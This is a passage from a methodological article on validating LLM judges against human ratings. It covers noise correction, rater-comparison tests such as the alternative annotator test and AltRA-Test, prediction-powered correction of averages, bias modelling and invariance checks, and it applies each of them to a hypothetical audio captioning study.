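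Noise in human ratings does not fully explain every low correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's estimates and people's ratings of how safe places look. The reliability was 0.138 for a single rating and 0.525 for each image's average rating. Correcting for noise by dividing the correlation by the square root of 0.525, about 0.72 (the paper prints 0.737), raises it only to about 0.36. For Tiwari's two small judges, the correction is negligible because the average of the nine raters had a reliability of 0.996.

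### Comparing the judge with a person

Many papers conclude that the judge is as good as a human rater by comparing its correlation with human ratings to the correlation between human raters. This comparison is valid only if both correlations use the same kinds of scores.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how far apart the possible yardsticks can be. It concerns scores for the fluency of people speaking a second language, with 80 raters:

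- Two single raters would correlate at about 0.37.
- A single rater correlated with the 80-rater average at 0.62.
- A perfect scorer could correlate with that average at about 0.99.

All three figures describe the same people. A scorer that reached 0.62 against the average would seem far better than a human by the first figure, as good as a human by the second, and poor by the third. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) warns against treating a noise-corrected figure as the level a human reaches, so it calculates one limit for a typical person compared with the average of the others and another for an ideal model with no noise.

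In November 2026, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CineMME*, checked a judge that scores answers to questions about short narrative videos. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares each answer with a reference answer and scores it from 0 to 10. Two human experts scored 110 of the same answers:

| Comparison | Spearman's ρ | Scores within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 with expert 2 | 0.775 | 71.8% |
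| Judge with the experts' average | 0.758 | 58.2% |
| Judge with expert 1 | 0.756 | 63.6% |
| Judge with expert 2 | 0.673 | 51.8% |

The first two coefficients are almost equal, but this does not show that the judge agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. The first compares two individuals, while the second compares the judge with an average, in which some of the individual error has cancelled out. Liu and colleagues note that the two comparisons use different reference scores, and they report the comparisons only descriptively.

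The last two rows allow a fairer comparison. With one expert at a time, the judge averages 0.71, somewhat below the 0.775 between the experts. We can also work out what a third expert would have scored against the average. If that person were as reliable as the other two, the expected correlation would be

$$\sqrt{r\,R_k} = \sqrt{0.775\times 0.873}\approx 0.82$$

The judge's 0.758 is also below that. The difference is modest, and 110 answers are too few to settle it, but the judge looks slightly less consistent with the experts than another expert would be.

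The April 2026 study lacks the correlation between the two students' scores, which is needed to compare the judge with a human rater. Assuming that the researchers averaged the two students' scores, the same formula shows that a third student would match the judge's 0.816 for sound if the two students correlated with each other at about 0.77. For vision, the break-even correlation is about 0.67. If the students' correlation was below the break-even value, the judge predicted their average better than a typical student would, and if it was above, the judge did worse.

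The mismatch grows with the number of raters. Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare the judge's correlation with the average of 16 managers, 0.715 over all four qualities, with an average correlation of 0.158 between pairs of managers. They conclude that the judge agrees with the group more consistently than any single expert agrees with another. This can't be right as worded, because some pairs of managers reached 0.88. A typical manager should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of 16 others, which is a fairer comparison than 0.158. The judge's 0.715 is still much higher, so their main point holds.

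A direct way to compare a model judge with human raters is to treat each person in turn as the judge. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) correlated each of 36 participants' ratings with the average of the other participants, and found that a GPT-5 judge did better than 29 of them. GPT-5's ratings predicted the group average about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants. Adding participants improved the prediction substantially, but averaging several runs of GPT-5 helped only a little, probably because its runs tend to repeat the same errors.

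Even a fair comparison is weak evidence about the judge if people barely agree with each other. Sayyad and colleagues compared the judge with one person at a time. On five of eight qualities, its correlation with a person was within 0.07 of the correlation between two people. On the handling of accents, for example, the correlation was 0.04 for the judge and 0.08 between people. Both are close to zero, so a judge that gave random scores would have come about as close to the human figure.

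### Items on which people agree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, showed how disagreement among people can flatter a judge. One of their datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each item. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the most common human one. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

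| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge exceeded human agreement on the disputed items and fell below it on the clear ones, so overall it seemed to match human agreement. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create an illusion that the judge approximates the human majority.

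If two people choose between two labels and disagree on more than half of the items, a judge that labels at random will, on average, agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. When the people disagree about an item, any judge must match exactly one of them, so its agreement with each averages 50% while their agreement with each other is 0%. On the items where they agree, the figures are 100% for the people and still 50% on average for a random judge. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a random labeller.

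The gap on the clear items comes partly from how the researchers chose them. People score 1.00 there because the researchers picked items on which the raters agreed, and a sixth person would presumably have disagreed with the other five sometimes. The two columns also measure different things, like the first two rows for *CineMME*, since one compares individuals and the other compares majorities. The judge gave a different label on 11% of the unanimous items, which is more telling because random error in the human labels can't easily explain it.

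The judge in that experiment is old, and the researchers did not tune its prompt, so the 11% is weak evidence about current models, but the warning about averages still applies. In their data on the relevance of summaries, the choice of human score changed which judge looked best. On the most disputed summaries, Mistral Large had a higher ρ than Claude 3 Sonnet with the median of three raters (0.42 against 0.36), but a lower one with a single rater (0.19 against 0.22).

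Later work questions whether all disagreement is noise. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers items for which more than one rating is reasonable. If raters must choose a single answer, their choices can differ even though each would have accepted the other's. The paper instead has them mark every answer they find reasonable, which captures more information when the instructions leave room for interpretation. Caption scores have the same problem because the April 2026 rubric doesn't specify how much to deduct for a missing voice. One student might give 0.5 and another 0.7 without either making a mistake, but the attenuation formula would count that difference as error around a single true score.

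Newer studies also include cases where people agree almost perfectly, so noise in the human ratings can explain little of a judge's disagreement with them. Ravideshik and Kejriwal's two annotators correlated at 0.967, and the best of their judges reached 0.920 with the annotators' average. Yet the coefficients were lowest for the matching pairs, where both annotators gave nearly everything a top score. Selecting items on which people agree can therefore narrow the range of scores and lower ρ for a reason unrelated to the judge. It can also widen the range. Elangovan and colleagues found that people agree more on the highest and lowest ratings than on the middle ones, so a set of unanimous items may consist largely of extremes, which are easy to rank.

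The students' agreement in the captioning study would need the same care, because the gap between factual and counterfactual captions would raise their overall correlation, just as it raises the judge's. Suppose their sound scores had the averages and spread assumed earlier and correlated with each other at 0.8 over all 200 captions. Within each half, they would correlate at about 0.63. The highest expected correlation between a judge and the students' average would be about 0.88 within each half, compared with 0.94 over the whole sample.

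## Stronger tests of a judge with a small set of human ratings

Separate correlations for the factual and counterfactual captions would still not show whether the judge could replace a rater or whether its average scores are right. A few hundred human scores are enough to test both. Other methods test for particular faults, such as a preference for long captions.

### Leaving out one rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge could replace a human rater. The test leaves out one rater at a time, then checks whether that rater or the judge agrees more with the remaining raters.

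Suppose three raters give a caption 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the judge gives it 0.6 (the numbers are invented). For scores like these, the test measures distance as the root mean square difference from the other raters' scores:

| Rater left out | Judge's distance from the other two | Left-out rater's distance from the other two | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5) | 0.16 | 0.25 | Judge |
| B (0.7) | 0.16 | 0.16 | Tie |
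| C (0.8) | 0.10 | 0.22 | Judge |

Researchers repeat this for every caption. For each rater, they calculate the share of captions on which the judge was at least as close, $p_J$, and the share on which the rater was at least as close, $p_H$. Ties count for both sides. A paired t-test then checks whether

$$p_J > p_H - \varepsilon$$

The margin ε makes the test easier for the judge to pass, because the judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

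With three raters, the judge must win against two, and the correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.018 for the weaker of the two wins. If there are no ties and ε is 0.15, the judge must be closer than each of those two raters on about 53% of 100 captions, or about 50% of 200.

The choice of margin strongly affects whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets, almost every model failed with a margin below 0.05 and almost every model passed with one above 0.3. Researchers should therefore fix the margin before they see the results.

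#### Why two students are too few

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, with 30 items as the minimum for the t-test. The April 2026 study had enough captions but only two raters, both students. With two raters, the test compares the judge and one student by their distance from the other student, so there is no group opinion to match. A judge whose score falls between the two students' scores is closer to each student than the other student is, so it passes both comparisons even if one student was right and the other careless. A third student who scored 100 of the same captions would have made the test possible.

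The test assumes that the raters' collective opinion is close to the truth. A judge that always gave the exact average of the raters' scores would win or tie every comparison, even if that average were wrong. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend using expert raters where possible. They also warn that a judge is unlikely to pass if the raters disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell whether the judge or a given rater is closer to the group.

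#### Faults that a correlation misses, and the reverse

Because the test uses the scores themselves, it can detect errors that don't affect Spearman's ρ. The invented judge that scored every caption $0.5 + 0.5h$ had a ρ of 1 but was 0.29 too high on average, so it would fail against raters who mostly agree. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for people who care only about order, which replaces the scores with ranks, and this judge would pass it.

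The test can also pass a judge that ranks items badly. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5, Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts, the lowest of six models. Yet it was at least as close as the left-out expert in 62% of comparisons, the highest share of the six. Calderon and colleagues traced this to one quality, consistency, for which 89% of the experts' ratings were 5s. Mistral passed the test on consistency because it also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave 5s only about 30% of the time.

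Scores for sound on counterfactual videos could produce the same result. If most captions there deserve a score near 0, a judge that gives nearly all of them 0 will agree closely with the raters even if it can't tell a poor caption from a slightly better one. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer scores more weight. Reporting the correlation between the judge and the raters within each half would also reveal the problem.

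An error in a reference caption helps a judge on this test if the judge relies on the reference as the raters do. If three text-only raters take points off a caption for mentioning wind that the reference omits, a judge that does the same will match them. A judge that allowed for an incomplete reference would do worse than the left-out rater on that caption.

### Raters who score different captions

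The alternative annotator test needs to know who gave each score, and each rater has to score many of the same items as the others. Datasets often don't meet these conditions, because crowd workers come and go and many publishers leave out the raters' identities. AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, needs only three human scores for each item, and it doesn't matter who gave them. It works like this:

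1. Draw a new sample of items from the original ones, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Pick three human scores at random for each item and calculate the agreement across all items, $R_h$.
3. Replace one of the three scores with the judge's and calculate the agreement again, $R_m$.
4. Repeat these steps a few hundred times.

With the default settings, the judge passes if the following holds in at least 95% of the repetitions:

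$$1 - R_m < 1.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

Putting the judge in a person's place may therefore raise disagreement by at most 10%. The agreement measure, Krippendorff's α, divides the disagreement within items by the disagreement expected by chance, which grows with the spread of the scores. In samples like the one from April 2026, a large gap between factual and counterfactual captions increases that spread, but it does so on both sides of the inequality, so the effect mostly cancels out. An easy mix of items that raises a correlation therefore does little to help a judge pass.

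#### How well the test works

Omar and colleagues first tried the method on simulated ratings, for which they knew the right answers. A judge that made fewer errors than people passed 98% of the time with 200 items and 88% with 100. A judge that made more errors than people passed less than 5% of the time. At the same rate of wrong passes, AltRA-Test accepted more good judges than the alternative annotator test. The results hardly changed when each simulated rater scored only a few items.

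They could also check one real dataset, CIFAR-10H, against an answer key. People had sorted its small photographs into ten categories, and the original labels show which answers were right. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

On the real datasets, judges passed in little more than a third of cases, and the result depended heavily on the task. All 11 models that Omar and colleagues tried on restaurant reviews passed when they predicted the star rating with the default prompt, which asked them to reason before answering. On the image captions of Flickr8K-Expert, none of the ten passed. The human raters there agreed closely, at 0.87, which made the standard strict, since the rule allowed agreement to fall only to about 0.857. The best judge narrowly failed, bringing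 the panel's agreement down to 0.85.

Passing the test means little when the human raters hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, and both of their audio datasets are far below that.

The April 2026 study would need a third score per caption for sound and another for vision. Several people could share that work, each scoring 40 or 50 captions.

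#### Errors that can still pass

Omar and colleagues point out that their test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters. One of their simulations included a shared bias, and poor judges still rarely passed. But each simulated rater made errors independently, and half of those errors were the same wrong answer. A faulty reference caption is a harder case because it misleads every reader at once.

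A judge can also pass with averages that are clearly wrong. Suppose people's scores and the judge's contain random errors of the same size, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the judge also scores every caption too low by an amount $b$. If we measure disagreement by squared differences, replacing one of three people raises it by $b^2/3$ relative to the variance of one person's error. With enough captions, the judge passes as long as

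$$\frac{b^2}{3\times 0.15^2} < 0.1$$

or $b$ is below about 0.08. If the judge is too harsh only on counterfactual captions, which make up half of the sample, $b$ can reach almost 0.12. An error of that size would account for nearly a third of the reported fall from 0.60 to 0.23. Running the test separately on each half would bring the limit back to 0.08, which is still too large for someone who wants to know the size of the fall.

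### Correcting an average

Human scores can also correct the judge's averages directly. Calderon and colleagues mention several methods for this, including prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, the researcher takes the judge's average over all captions and adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the captions that people rated. With $N$ captions in all and a randomly chosen set $S$ of $n$ rated ones,

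$$\text{corrected average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(H_i - J_i)$$

If the judge is consistently 0.1 too generous, the second term is about −0.1 and cancels the error. Judges that rank systems well can still need this correction, as in *MMAC*, where the judges' score levels differed.

Here is how the correction could work for the April 2026 study, with 250 captions in each half and 100 of them rated. The judge's averages are the published ones, but the human-minus-judge differences are invented:

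| Half | Judge's average | Human minus judge, on rated captions | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| Counterfactual | 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.28 |
| Gap | 0.37 | −0.09 | 0.28 |

Suppose the difference between the human score and the judge's score varies from caption to caption with a standard deviation of 0.15. The correction for each half then has a standard error of $0.15/\sqrt{100} = 0.015$. For the gap, the two errors combine to

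$$\sqrt{0.015^2 + 0.015^2} \approx 0.021$$

The corrected gap would be 0.28, plus or minus about 0.04. In this invented case, we could conclude that the judge's scores made the fall look larger than it was.

#### Comparing the human scores directly

Selvakumar and colleagues could also have compared the students' average scores for the 100 captions in each half. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 within each half, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.028. A fall of 0.37 would be about 13 times that, so they could have confirmed the main finding from the students' scores alone, if the 200 captions came from the same model and prompt.

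The correction improves on this only modestly, because so many of the captions are already rated that the judge's scores for the rest add little. The 0.021 doesn't include the uncertainty from which videos happened to be in the study. For a claim about other videos of the same kind, the standard error would be about 0.024 with the correction and 0.028 without it, assuming the judge's scores are as spread out as people's.

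A judge helps more when it scores thousands of captions and people rate only a small share, but the gain depends on its accuracy. If the judge's scores and the human ratings have the same spread, the simple correction is more precise than the human average alone only when scores and ratings correlate above 0.5 within the group being averaged. Below that, the judge's scores add more noise than they remove. Without correlations for each half, readers can't tell how much a correction would help.

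The experiments that blocked parts of the network would benefit more from a correction, since their results depend on the judge's scale. The difference between human and judge ratings on ordinary captions may not apply to captions from an altered network, so people would have to rate some of those too. If people rated 100 captions from each condition, a rise from 0.23 to 0.35 would have a margin of error of about ±0.04, small enough to show that the rise was real.

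#### What the correction aims at

The corrected average estimates the average rating the same raters would have given if they had rated all the captions. If the raters read the same faulty references as the judge, the correction does not remove the resulting error.

With scores from people who hear the recordings, the formula also corrects for faulty references. Listeners' scores would probably differ more from the judge's. If the standard deviation of the difference rose to 0.25, the correction to the gap would have a standard error of 0.035, which is still small compared with a fall of 0.37. The listeners would have to score captions on the judge's scale, because forced choices like those Chandra and colleagues collected show which of two captions people prefer but can't correct an average score.

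### Modelling where the judge and people differ

An average difference doesn't show which captions the judge gets wrong. Bridge, a statistical model from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, relates the differences to features of the text such as length or sentiment. It assumes that every item has a hidden human score $Z^h$ and that the judge works from a distorted version of it:

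$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots$$

Each $X$ is a feature the researcher chooses, and each $\gamma$ measures how far that feature pushes the judge's score away from the score people would give. If $X_1$ is the length of a caption, a positive $\gamma_1$ means the judge favours long captions more than people do.

Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the hidden scores from how likely the judge is to give each possible rating. They find this from the model's output probabilities or by running the model many times. They then convert the probabilities to $Z^l$ and fit a regression that predicts the human ratings from $Z^l$ and the features.

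The simplest case is a yes/no verdict. Suppose the judge accepts a caption with probability 80%. Then $Z^l$ is the log odds, $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If β is 1 and the caption's length adds 0.7 to the judge's score, the human score is about 0.69. With the human cutoff at zero, a person would have a 67% chance of accepting the caption.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the model with six LLM judges on two sets of chatbot answers. The adjusted scores predicted human ratings better than the raw ones, even when the model used no features. The method also gives a confidence interval and a p-value for each γ, so researchers can test whether an apparent bias is more than chance. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, which measures a judge's bonus for its own family, has a similar purpose but uses the average human score directly.

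For the April 2026 judge, two useful features would be whether the video is counterfactual and whether the caption ends with a question to the user, as most examples in the judge's prompt do. A negative γ for the first would mean that the judge is harsher than people on counterfactual captions of the same quality, and so exaggerates the fall. The scores from 0 to 1 would need to be sorted into bands or modeled with Maia Polo and colleagues' extension for continuous ratings.

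Bridge can find only the differences that a researcher chooses to test for, and 200 rated captions are too few to test for many. A feature may also seem to matter only because it is correlated with another. For example, longer captions name more sounds, so an apparent effect of length could be an effect of the number of sounds. Even a clear difference between the judge and the human raters doesn't show which of them is at fault, because people have biases too.

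Bridge also can't detect a faulty reference if the raters read only text. When the raters and the judge both take points off a caption for mentioning wind that the reference doesn't list, the deduction becomes part of the hidden "human" score. If the raters heard the clips, Bridge could measure the problem. The researcher would count the sounds in each caption that the reference lacks, and a negative γ for that count would show that the judge takes off more points for them than the listeners do.

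### Edits that should not change the score

Researchers don't need human scores to test whether a harmless edit changes a judge's score. In May 2026, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues ran this test on five image-caption scorers, including one LLM judge (*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*). These scorers compare a caption with the image, without a reference caption.

The test captions were simple sentences such as "There is a dog". Agarwal and colleagues turned the images upside down, rotated them by ten degrees or moved the main object to another corner. They also added adjectives that don't change what the picture shows, such as "American" or "African" before "bed". To check that the edits were harmless, they showed people 480 pairs of originals and edited versions. In 97.3% of pairs, most raters found both versions acceptable, and in 96.6%, most had no preference.

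Turning the image upside down still raised the scores by about 6 to 8%, and moving an object from the top left corner to the bottom right raised them by about 7 to 9%. Rotation changed the scores by 4 to 6%.

Uneven shifts can change a ranking, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured how often an edit reversed the order of two captioning systems. When the systems' average scores differed by only 0.7%, the order reversed in up to about 37% of cases. This is a deliberately hard test, and reversals would be less common between systems with scores further apart.

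As a remedy, they also measured how much each caption's score moved under the harmless edits and subtracted a share of that amount from the score. This roughly halved the typical movement and barely changed the scores' correlation with those of two other caption scorers. These results did not show that the new scores were closer to human ratings.

A test of the April 2026 judge would have to change the captions, because the judge reads only text and edits to the picture can't affect it. Researchers could remove the closing question to the user or list the same sounds in another order, then score all 200 captions again. These edits shouldn't change the scores. The test also needs edits that should lower the scores, as the deliberate flaws in the speaking-style study's captions did, because a judge that gave every caption 0.5 would pass a test with only the first kind of edit.

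Feng and colleagues add a check on whether a judge's preferences are consistent. If it prefers answer A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. They count how many preferences would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Across 13 models, those with fewer contradictions tended to do better on two benchmarks with answer keys, so consistency is some evidence of accuracy. The check is less useful for caption scores, because a single set of scores always produces a consistent ranking.

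Replacing the reference caption would test whether it is right, which none of these edits does. A researcher could have the judge score each candidate against each of the five AudioCaps captions for its clip. For 200 candidates, this would take 1,000 prompts and no new ratings. If a candidate's score ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on whose caption was the reference, much of the score would reflect what one annotator chose to mention. This test would still miss a mistake that all five annotators made.
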